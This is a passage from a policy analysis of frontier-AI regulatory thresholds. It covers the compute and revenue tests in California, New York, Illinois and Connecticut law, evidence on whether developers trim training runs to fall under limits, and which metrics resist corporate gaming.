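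The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A developer that releases a model at 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold. The law sets no minimum share for later training, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos proposed 15%. The word "material" may still let developers leave out trivial changes.

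SB 53 does not mention synthetic data or distillation. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a student model on private text, and a larger model used another 10^26 operations to generate that text. Under the EU's guidelines, the total is 1.5 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that only the 5 × 10^25 used to train the student counts. The state could answer that the law specifies what the count "shall include", which doesn't rule out counting more.

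The law also defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company B adds 5 × 10^25. The model has now taken 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model under California law, but neither company is a frontier developer because neither has used 10^26 itself. Under the EU's one-third rule, B would probably become the provider and have to count A's compute as well as its own.

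### Two levels of duty

SB 53 places some duties on every frontier developer and additional ones on a "large frontier developer". Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

| SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
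| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

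The last row matters most. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the section on civil penalties applies only to large developers. Employees can still sue a smaller developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, or anyone under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The law doesn't limit revenue to AI products or to sales in California. If one investor controls both an AI laboratory with revenue of $20 million and a supermarket chain with revenue of $2 billion, the laboratory is a large frontier developer.

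The text does not define "control", so it leaves similar doubt about minority investors and equal joint ventures as the ownership tests in export controls do. It doesn't define "gross revenues" either. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company's marketplace, and the cloud company keeps 20%. The developer's revenue is $600 million if it counts everything customers paid and $480 million if it counts only the share it received.

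The test uses the previous year's revenue, so it applies late to fast-growing companies. A developer with revenue of $50 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 does not count as large until January 2027, however many models it releases before then.

A company gains little by deliberately keeping its annual revenue under $500 million. Suppose the extra duties cost $2 million a year and each dollar of sales brings in 30 cents of profit. Forgoing about $6.7 million of sales would then cost as much as the duties, so giving up sales saves money only if the company's revenue would otherwise be less than about $506.7 million. Moving a few invoices from December to January costs much less, but those sales count toward the following year's revenue, so a growing company can delay the duties by a year at most.

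Revenue will probably play a larger role over time in determining which developers face the heavier duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's alert, notes that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 now but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test keeps the heavier duties away from new entrants even as frontier-scale training becomes common. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though unlike the European Commission it cannot change them itself. It must consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether it meets a threshold, and whether outsiders can check.

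### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test much closer to SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had agreed on changes, which she signed in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

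The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with the Senate's amending bill (2026).

| | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled model | Also a frontier model if its own compute cost is above $5 million | No separate test |
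| Large developer | More than $100 million spent in total on compute for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |
| Universities | Academic research exempt at any accredited university | Academic research exempt only at universities in New York |
| Sale of a model | Buyer of all rights takes over the duties | Disclosure statement must be renewed |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

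The first version measured cost by published cloud prices, so a developer with its own cheap chips could not claim a lower cost. But it counted only the final training run, not failed ones.

The clause on distilled models was the most direct attempt in any of these laws to deal with training done in another model. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the ordinary threshold. That is not far from the tenfold reduction that Pistillo and Villalobos suggested. The student model in the earlier example, which used 4.5 × 10^24 operations, would have cost about $3 million to train and stayed exempt.

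The distillation clause was narrower than it looks, because the duties applied only to large developers. A start-up that spent $8 million distilling another company's frontier model would have made a frontier model, but it would have needed 13 such projects to pass the $100 million threshold for a large developer. The clause would mainly have covered companies that trained both the teacher and the student. This includes companies that never released the teacher (an "incognito" teacher), since the definition of a frontier model depended on training, not release. The amended law drops the clause, so a student trained with less than 10^26 operations now creates no duties of its own, even if the same company trained its teacher.

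New York's amended definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer match California's, but New York also defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If two sister companies each put 6 × 10^25 operations into the same model, New York can treat them as one developer that used 1.2 × 10^26. California's SB 53 has no such definition, and although it adds up affiliates' revenue, it does not expressly add up their compute.

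Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services. A privately held developer, or one with a privately held parent, has to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. This gives officials the information they need to trace affiliates. However, a developer has to file only if it accepts that it is large, and the difficult cases are developers that think they are not. The department can write further rules, which could help.

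### Illinois, Connecticut and a reversed incentive

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and the same treatment of affiliates. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028, so crossing the $500 million threshold adds more obligations in Illinois than in the other states. The engrossed version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also includes New York's wording on groups acting in concert.

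Connecticut enacted SB 5 in May 2026 with the same compute and revenue thresholds. The law protects whistleblowers but does not require a safety framework (Morrison Foerster, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, 2026).

Since all four laws use the same numbers, a developer gains little from choosing one of these states over another. Leaving all four markets would be expensive. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Moving a headquarters would not help, because New York's law, for instance, also applies to models that a company trains elsewhere and offers in the state.

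As introduced, a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covered any model with either more than 10^26 operations or a compute cost above $100 million. The developer of a covered model would not be liable for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that the model helped cause if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly.

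This would give developers a reason to exceed the limit. A company planning a run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations could add just over 5 × 10^24 more, for about $3.5 million, and gain protection against claims that could bankrupt it. Any bunching of training runs would then appear just above the threshold. The bill did not define compute cost, so a developer might also try to reach $100 million in compute cost by including failed runs or paying for expensive cloud services.

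### Will federal law override the states?

Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, and the federal government has taken several steps towards limiting state AI laws. President Trump issued an executive order with that aim shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. But when Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the federal government had not challenged the California or New York law. Wilson Sonsini thought SB 315's audit requirement might make it more vulnerable to a federal challenge.

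Congress could override the state laws more directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would displace state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The state laws were still in place in early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected that the midterm election results would leave the patchwork of state laws in place but could lead to a federal standard.

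### Three ways to organise a developer

The choice between cost and revenue matters most when one company trains a model and another earns money from it. The three hypothetical cases below all involve a general-purpose model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, cost about $140 million in compute, and is offered in all the states concerned.

1. A technology company with revenue of $20 billion has a research subsidiary with no revenue, and the subsidiary trains the model.
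2. An independent start-up with revenue of $30 million trains the model.
3. The same start-up trains the model and then sells all rights in it to an unrelated retailer, which has revenue of $5 billion and has never trained a model.

| Case | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research subsidiary | Full duties | Full duties, because of the parent's revenue |
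| Start-up | Full duties | Lighter duties, without the main civil penalties |
| Model sold after training | Retailer has full duties | Start-up has lighter duties; retailer apparently has none |

Connecticut's law would classify the three cases the same way, but it only requires whistleblower protection. SB 1047 would have covered the subsidiary and the start-up, because it had no revenue threshold and the training run cost more than $100 million.

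Putting a laboratory in a separate company changes nothing as long as the parent controls it. The parent could give up control by reducing its stake, but it would then be paying for research that someone else directs.

By moving from cost to revenue, the legislatures gave up coverage of some well-funded start-ups. Investment isn't revenue, so a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a model as powerful as any on the market without having to publish a safety framework. The states presumably accepted this to protect new companies. But the exemption applies regardless of how dangerous the model is, and a company with little revenue may also have less money to spend on safety.

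The sale shows the largest gap. The retailer isn't a frontier developer because it hasn't trained a model, so its $5 billion in revenue doesn't count. The start-up is a frontier developer, but not a large one. If one company had trained the model and earned the retailer's revenue, it would have had all the duties.

Several details narrow the gap. Selling the model to the retailer probably counts as deploying it, because deploying includes making a model available to a third party for use. The start-up would then have to publish its basic report. If the retailer had ordered the model in advance, it might have "initiated the training", or, in New York and Illinois, the two companies might count as a group acting in concert. If the retailer bought the start-up instead of the model, the two would become affiliates, and the start-up would count as large because of the retailer's revenue.

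New York's original clause dealt with the sale directly, but only if the seller kept no rights to the model. A start-up that kept a licence to use the model would still have had the duties. The amended law and the Illinois law require a new disclosure statement whenever ownership of a model changes. That duty also applies only to large frontier developers, and neither company in this example is one.

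No developer is widely known to have restructured to escape these laws. Such a move would be hard to spot, because private companies seldom publish their revenue and a company that considers itself exempt files no list of owners. Developers also have little motive so far. California's law has applied only since January 2026, New York's and most of Illinois' start a year later, and the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53's findings. Illinois' yearly audits could strengthen the motive from 2028, because a developer can't satisfy the audit requirement with a document it has already written.

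## Has any developer trained a model to fall just under a limit?

Public estimates of training compute do not show that any developer has trained a model to fall just under a limit, but they are so rough that they would probably not show it even if several had. Economists deal with hidden motives by looking at many products at once, which has worked well for cars.

### How to find bunching

Bunching is a surplus of products just on the favourable side of a limit, usually with a gap on the other side. Economists measure it by estimating what the distribution would look like without the limit, normally a smooth curve, and comparing that with the actual distribution.

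Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, applied this method to Japan's fuel-economy rules, which set targets that fell in steps as cars got heavier. Until the rules changed, the target dropped from 13 kilometres per litre to 10.5 when a car's weight reached 1,520 kilograms. A carmaker just below any step could therefore get an easier target by adding a little weight.

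They had government data on every version of every new car sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. The estimate took four steps:

1. They sorted the cars into bins 10 kilograms wide and counted the cars in each bin.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins where the target changed.
3. They subtracted the curve from the real count in each of those bins. The difference is the excess.
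4. The extra cars must have come from somewhere, so they raised the curve over the lighter weights just below each step until the total under the curve matched the real number of cars. This changes the excess, so they repeated the calculation until it settled.

The table shows four of the steps. The expected and actual counts follow from the excess and the ratio that Ito and Sallee report.

| Weight at which the target fell | Years | Expected in that bin | Found | Excess | Standard error |
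| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,520 kg | 2001–2008 | 104 | 389 | 285 | 8 |
| 2,020 kg | 2001–2008 | 17 | 144 | 127 | 9 |
| 1,660 kg | 2009–2013 | 26 | 107 | 81 | 5 |
| 2,280 kg | 2009–2013 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 4 |

They estimate that carmakers made about 10% of the cars heavier because of the rules, by an average of 110 kilograms. The best evidence that the rules were the cause is that the clusters moved when the government moved the steps in 2009. It is hard to think of another reason why carmakers would suddenly prefer the new weights.

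Two details matter for AI. The last row has more than twice as many cars as expected, but the numbers are too small for the excess to be statistically significant. Also, the gap on the unfavourable side of the threshold can be hard to see even when the cluster is obvious. Ito and Sallee found no obvious holes in the distribution, because the extra cars had come from a wide range of lighter weights.

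### How many models are near the limits?

Developers benefit from staying below the EU's training-compute threshold, so if they were deliberately avoiding it, models should cluster just below 10^25 FLOP and be scarce just above it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and had numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of them.

| Estimated training compute in FLOP | Models |
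| --- | --- |
| 1.0 to 1.25 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.25 to 2 × 10^25 | 3 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 to 10 × 10^25 | 4 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |
| At least 10^25, no figure | 8 |

Epoch AI listed another 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out.

The two models above 10^26 were xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI has since put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run it knows of. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected between 10 and 80 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, depending on how fast investment grows.

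If developers were avoiding the limit, there should be a gap in the first row. Instead, that row holds six models, when it would hold about two if the 23 models between 10^25 and 10^26 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. So there is a small surplus just above the limit, whereas bunching would produce a surplus just below it.

But this is weak evidence of how developers respond to the AI Act. The newest models on the list came out in May 2025, before the Act's duties applied, so any response by their developers could only have been in anticipation of those duties. Three of the six estimates are also imprecise, and the list leaves out models below the limit, where models trained to avoid it would cluster.

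### Why the test is weak for AI models

If the same density of models continues below 10^25, the band from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 should contain about two models. If avoidance had doubled that to four, nobody could tell, because four or more models would appear in the band by chance nearly one time in five.

An analyst would also have trouble drawing the smooth curve because the data are sparse. In the median year, Epoch AI counted three notable models that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Many developers also keep their compute figures secret. Epoch AI had figures for 44 of the 70 notable new base models in 2023. The missing models may not be a random sample, since a developer that wanted to stay under a limit quietly would have a reason not to publish its figures.

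When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. To check this method, it applied it to models whose compute was already known, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the test cases lie just below the EU limit:

| Model | Compute from published details | Estimate from benchmark scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
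| Meta's Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

The method put both models on the wrong side of the limit. Errors like these would hide a real cluster of models just under the limit. If estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, only about 13% of models with a true value of 9 × 10^24 would appear between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and about 44% would appear to be over the limit.

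Estimates based on published details are better but far from exact. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the best confidence grade, "Confident", means that the true figure is probably within a factor of three of the estimate. A model recorded at 9 × 10^24 could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25. Even an exact figure might differ from the legal one, because Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data is private.

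Developers may not aim for a point just below a limit, because they have to allow for uncertainty about which compute counts and for training that runs longer than planned. Japanese carmakers, by contrast, could hit a target weight to within 10 kilograms. A cautious developer might stop at 7 × 10^24, where its model would not look as if it had been trained to avoid the limit.

Growth in training compute is a further problem, because a comparison of models before and after a rule would mostly measure that growth. The average new car in Japan became only 19% heavier between 2001 and 2013, so the distribution of weights barely moved while the rules changed. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the leading developers' runs go from 80% of a limit to the limit in about seven weeks. Frontier compute would have grown about fifteenfold in the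 20 months between the political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023 and the start of the duties.

### The closest candidates

With so few models, the alternative is to look at individual cases. The closest one to the EU limit is from 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, the larger of its two new models uses 49 billion parameters on each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

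6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 3% below the threshold. DeepSeek also had a possible motive, because it released the model's weights, and developers of open models lose exemptions when they cross 10^25.

But DeepSeek trained the smaller model, with 13 billion active parameters, on nearly the same amount of text, 32 trillion tokens. That run took only about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit cannot explain why it stopped there. DeepSeek seems to have used one data plan for both models. In the report's introduction, DeepSeek attributes the design to the computation needed to process very long texts and does not mention a legal limit.

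Chip supply may also have mattered. DeepSeek trained an earlier model, V3, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, that cluster would need about 140 days for a run of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat longer than the two to four months that large runs usually take. 8-bit arithmetic would shorten the run, and DeepSeek may have had more chips by 2026. Still, a company with a few thousand export-grade chips could easily end up near 10^25 without thinking about the AI Act.

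The model is probably over the limit anyway. The remaining 3% is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train on about one trillion more tokens, and it would have to cover everything the formula leaves out, including the extra arithmetic for long texts and whatever part of post-training counts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more than the simple formula's 3.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek's design needs less compute for long texts, but a correction even half as large would use up the margin. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained the final model to imitate them. Under the Commission's guidelines, training the specialists arguably doesn't count, but running them to teach the final model does. A developer that wanted to stay under 10^25 would surely have left itself more room.

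The other candidates near 10^25 are older:

- **Llama 3 70B**, at 6.3 × 10^24, is 37% below the limit. Meta trained the 405B model in the same family with about four times the limit, so it was evidently willing to cross it.
- **Movie Gen**, Meta's video model, was slightly under 10^25. Meta announced it after it had already released the 405B model, so the same objection applies.
- **Qwen2.5 72B**, at 7.9 × 10^24, is 21% below. Alibaba had used 3.0 × 10^24 for the previous version, which suggests that it was still scaling up quickly.
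- **Yi Lightning**, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, was just under 10^25. A start-up's budget is explanation enough.
- **Inflection-2.5** could go on either side. Its developer, Inflection AI, said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 comes to 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI listed it at 10^25 instead, because it performed better than Inflection-2, which had used that much.

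A figure close to a limit proves little about the developer's intent. Inflection AI reported a total of about 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached their agreement. Limits tend to be round numbers, and developers also like round numbers when they plan or describe a run.

The pattern around 10^26 looks more suspicious at first. Executive Order 14110 set a reporting limit at that level from October 2023 to January 2025, and no model known to have exceeded it came out in that time. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, came out in February 2025, less than a month after President Trump revoked the order.

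Hardware explains this better than the law does. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which would have needed about six months to reach 10^26 operations at 40% of their peak speed. The first cluster of 100,000 H100s, xAI's in Memphis, wasn't ready until July 2024. That cluster would have taken about 135 days to train Grok-3, or half as long with twice the chips, so xAI must have done most of the training while the order was still in force. The order also required only a report to the government, which gave developers little reason to give up a better model.

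OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, was trained with an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 36% below the limit. The estimate is based on benchmark scores and has a margin of error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction, so the true figure could be between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26.

OpenAI then probably used less compute for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. This is the clearest case of a leading developer moving away from a limit, but no US rule with a limit of 10^26 was in force that month. New York's legislature had passed one and California's was considering another, so OpenAI may have been anticipating them, but the shift of effort to reasoning training is a much simpler explanation.

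A developer's statement that a limit had shaped its plans would be better evidence than any of these figures. Epoch AI's notes on the models above 10^25 mention costs, hardware, training data and benchmark scores, but no such statement.

### Why the chip cases are clearer

Anyone could see without a statistical test that Nvidia was designing its chips for China to fall just under the limits. The company publishes each chip's speed and memory bandwidth, so anyone can calculate how close the chip is to a limit. Most of the limits are exact, and customers can test the chips.

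Nvidia sells different versions of the same chip in different countries. The RTX 5090 shows what the RTX 5090D would have been without the export rules, so researchers don't need to estimate a distribution. No such comparison exists for AI models, because no developer is known to have trained a smaller model just for Europe.

For economic reasons, a developer is unlikely to train a model to fall just under a limit. Reducing the compute in its only training run would weaken the model in every market but avoid duties only where the limit applies. The developer could train a second model for Europe, but it would have to pay for another large run. Withholding the model from the EU would be cheaper, and would not create a cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP.

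### What disclosure would settle it

Erben and colleagues note that developers seldom report training compute and, when they do, often do not say how they estimated it. The information almost certainly exists, because computing costs so much that any major developer must keep careful internal accounts.

A model's final compute total would show whether it is close to a limit, but not why. To find out why, an investigator would need the developer's plan from before training began and a record of later changes. Ito and Sallee had similar data for cars, which let them follow individual car models through redesigns after Japan introduced a new subsidy in 2009 and see whether carmakers changed the weight, the fuel economy or both. If an AI model's planned compute fell from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP after a meeting with lawyers, that would be strong evidence that the developer was adjusting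 to the limit, but the same cut after a late delivery of chips would not be.

A good time to record a developer's plan is when it commits its chips to pre-training, usually no more than two weeks before the run starts. By then the developer has run smaller experiments and knows the size of the cluster, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest durations it is planning for. Erben and colleagues want developers to give notice at this point of any model that will cross the threshold, and to include these details. But a developer that plans to stay below the threshold would send no notice, so the models that matter most for this question would be missing. Officials would need the same details, and the final compute total, for models somewhat below the threshold as well.

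Good records could settle individual cases fairly soon, but a statistical test would take longer. Even with exact figures for every model, a regulator would need to expect about ten models in the band from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 before it could reliably detect a doubling of that number. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that would mean about 100 models in each tenfold range of compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts for 2028 of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, which leaves about 84 in between.

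## Which metric designs resist gaming?

Regulators can seldom prove that a developer trimmed a model to stay under a limit, so it helps to choose limits that companies gain little by staying under. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it the "governance misspecification problem" when a rule fails because it relies on the wrong proxy for its target.

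Four tests help to compare metrics:

1. How much of the capability of concern does a company lose by lowering the metric?
2. What does lowering it cost the company?
3. Can outsiders measure it?
4. How quickly does it go out of date?

Heim and Koessler judge training compute by a similar but longer list.

A metric needs to do well on only one of the first two tests. If lowering the number destroys the capability, the regulator has what it wanted. If lowering it costs more than complying with the legal duties, companies won't do it. A metric is easy to game when a company can lower the number cheaply and keep the capability.

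Compute has an unusual weakness on the second test. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, points out that compute costs money, so developers want to use less of it even without a law. US banking law, by contrast, sets stricter rules for larger banks, and companies generally want to grow.

The scores in this table are rough judgements based on the cases described earlier. "Good" always means the metric is hard to game on that test.

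| Metric | Capability lost | Cost of lowering it | Outside measurement | Ageing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Poor: the A800 and H800 still trained models well | Poor: the maker only has to remove or slow some links | Fair: tests show the speed, but rules differ on which links count | Fair: larger clusters need faster links |
| TPP | Fair: training suffers, but running a model for one user may not | Fair: switching off cores is easy, but the chip is worth less | Good: data sheets and laboratory tests | Poor: a gaming card had passed 4,800 by 2022 |
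| Performance density | Poor: idle silicon lowers it without slowing the chip | Good: every chip needs a larger die | Fair: someone must decide which dies count | Poor: finer manufacturing raises it |
| Memory bandwidth | Fair: running models suffers, training much less | Fair: slower memory is easy to fit, but the chip is worth less | Good: a short test program shows it | Fair: it has grown more slowly than TPP |
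| Aggregate TPP | Fair: splitting hampers large training runs but hardly affects running models | Poor: a customer can rent from several operators | Fair: chips are easy to count, their users are not | Poor: one new rack may exceed 12 million |
| Training FLOP | Fair: a plain cut weakens the model, but distillation can restore much of the loss | Poor: using less compute saves money | Fair: cloud records show the total but not what each operation was for | Poor: better methods need less compute every year |
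| Training cost | Poor: cheaper chips lower it without changing the model | Poor: companies want lower costs anyway | Poor: discounts and in-house chips obscure it | Poor: both chips and methods get cheaper |
| Revenue | Poor: the model stays the same | Good: the company has to give up sales | Fair: auditors can check it, but private companies seldom publish it | Good: it needs little adjustment except for inflation |

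Training cost is the weakest of the eight metrics. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a fixed dollar limit on training allows more computing over time even if nobody tries to avoid it.

Some of the other metrics work well in pairs. TPP and memory bandwidth each catch chips that the other misses, and memory bandwidth becomes outdated more slowly. From Nvidia's H100 to its B300, TPP rose about 3.8-fold and memory bandwidth 2.4-fold. Revenue is stable but provides no information about the model, so it pairs well with training compute, which provides some but becomes less meaningful each year.

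### Joining metrics with "or"

How a rule combines two metrics can matter more than which metrics it uses. Suppose a chip sells for $20,000, costs $8,000 to make, and exceeds one limit on arithmetic speed and another on memory bandwidth. Slowing the memory enough to meet its limit would lower the price buyers will pay by $6,000, and doing the same for arithmetic would lower it by $9,000. Doing both would lower it by $13,000, a little less than the sum, because slower arithmetic needs less data from memory.

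| The rule covers chips that exceed | Cheapest redesign | Price | Profit per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both limits ("and") | Slow the memory | $14,000 | $6,000 |
| Either limit ("or") | Slow both | $7,000 | Loss of $1,000 |

If a rule covers only chips that meet both an arithmetic-speed threshold and a second threshold, a maker can redesign a chip to fall below the second and still sell it with its full arithmetic speed. If meeting either threshold is enough, that redesign isn't worth making because the chip is still covered. The October 2022 chip rule and California's SB 1047 both joined their thresholds with "and".

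A rule that grants a benefit works the other way round. The January 2026 licence policy favours chips below both a TPP limit and a memory limit, so a chip that exceeds either limit loses the benefit. The policy therefore has the effect of an "or" rule, even though it uses the word "and".

The main objection to an "or" rule is that it covers harmless products. If 20 out of 100 products exceed the first limit, 25 exceed the second and 12 exceed both, an "and" rule covers 12 products and an "or" rule covers 33. Some of the extra 21 may have nothing to do with AI. For example, a network switch chip can move data much faster than 600 GB/s while doing almost no AI arithmetic, so an "or" version of the 2022 rule would have covered it.

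An "or" rule also misses chips that fall just below both limits. Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 is probably one of them. A regulator could cover such chips with a combined score, for example by dividing each measurement by its limit, adding the results and covering any chip that reaches 1.5. To avoid the rule, a chip at 99% of one limit would then have to stay below 51% of the other. But officials would have to justify how much weight each metric gets.

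### Adding up machines and models

In the 1990s, the United States limited exports of powerful computers by the speed of each machine, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which left a gap for buyers who combined machines. In August 2000 the licence limit for about 50 countries, including China and Russia, rose to 28,000 MTOPS. But people had already linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. A buyer could therefore get about 2.5 times the limit without buying any machine that needed a licence.

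Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that the skills to build clusters were available worldwide, including in China and India, though running a cluster was harder than building one. Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

In 1998, GAO suggested that the government consider rating each computer at the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to, and requiring manufacturers to block upgrades beyond the permitted level. The Commerce and Defense Departments studied other measures but not these. Rating computers by their maximum speed would have helped with machines that had empty processor slots, but it would have been less useful against clusters, since an owner can network almost any computer with others.

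An aggregation rule works only if somebody knows the total. The November 2026 rule can add up linked data centres because their operator knows what it runs. When a buyer collects computers from many shops, or a customer rents from unrelated cloud companies, no single shop or cloud company knows the total.

A rule can also count too much compute. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. The total is 10^26 FLOP, but they think the combination mostly pools abilities the models already had. They would therefore count only the largest model's compute, though they concede that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The European Commission is stricter and adds up the compute when a developer merges models' weights.

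### Presumptions that officials can override

The EU sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that officials can also designate models below it case by case. This gives developers less reason to stop just short of the threshold, but only if they expect officials to use this power.

Suppose an office can examine eight models a year, and 80 models below the compute threshold might warrant examination. If it picks at random, each model has a 10% chance of being examined. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, as a distilled model probably would. If that narrows the list to 16, each model on it has a 50% chance.

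Some models on the list will be the result of good engineering rather than avoidance. That would matter if the office wanted to punish avoidance, but it matters much less if the aim is to find capable models, since the capability is the same either way.

The strongest objection is to relying on a small office's attention. Two equally capable models may have different duties because officials happened to look at one first, and developers have a reason not to publish good benchmark results.

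### Rules about purpose

Anti-avoidance rules are common in tax law. Officials or courts applying them usually ask whether a main purpose of an arrangement was to gain an advantage that defeats the law's aim. LawAI notes that legal theorists generally accept that at least some rules have purposes, and that these purposes should guide interpretation.

In Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the comparison is with four areas of US law that already deal with companies that divide themselves up:

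- Corporate law lets a court "pierce the veil", or hold owners responsible when a separate company is a sham.
- Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- Labour law can treat several companies as one employer if they share management and operations.
- Banking regulators look at who controls a company as well as who owns it on paper.

These doctrines mostly depend on facts such as shared staff, shared money and control. If a developer moved half of a $1.2 billion research budget into a sister company, an investigator could establish the link between the two without proving intent. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such moves to be conspicuous, because so few companies are at the frontier.

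A test based on the developer's purpose is much harder to use against a change to a product. If one developer stops training just under 10^25 FLOP because it has run out of money and another does so on its lawyers' advice, the test would put duties only on the second, even if the two models were identical. It would also give companies a reason not to put such advice in writing.

A better test for products may be to judge effect rather than motive. A regulator could disregard a training arrangement that lowers the counted compute by a large factor but leaves the tested capability about the same. This treats developers alike regardless of motive. However, it also covers ordinary technical progress, and it depends on capability tests, which companies can game in other ways.

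### Duties that rise gradually

Companies trim training runs to stay within a limit because crossing it brings all the duties at once. They would gain less from trimming if the burden rose gradually. In the first section's invented example, the duties above 10^25 FLOP cost €3 million, and each cut of 10^23 FLOP costs the developer €200,000 in profit. The developer therefore saves money by trimming any run planned above the limit but below 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

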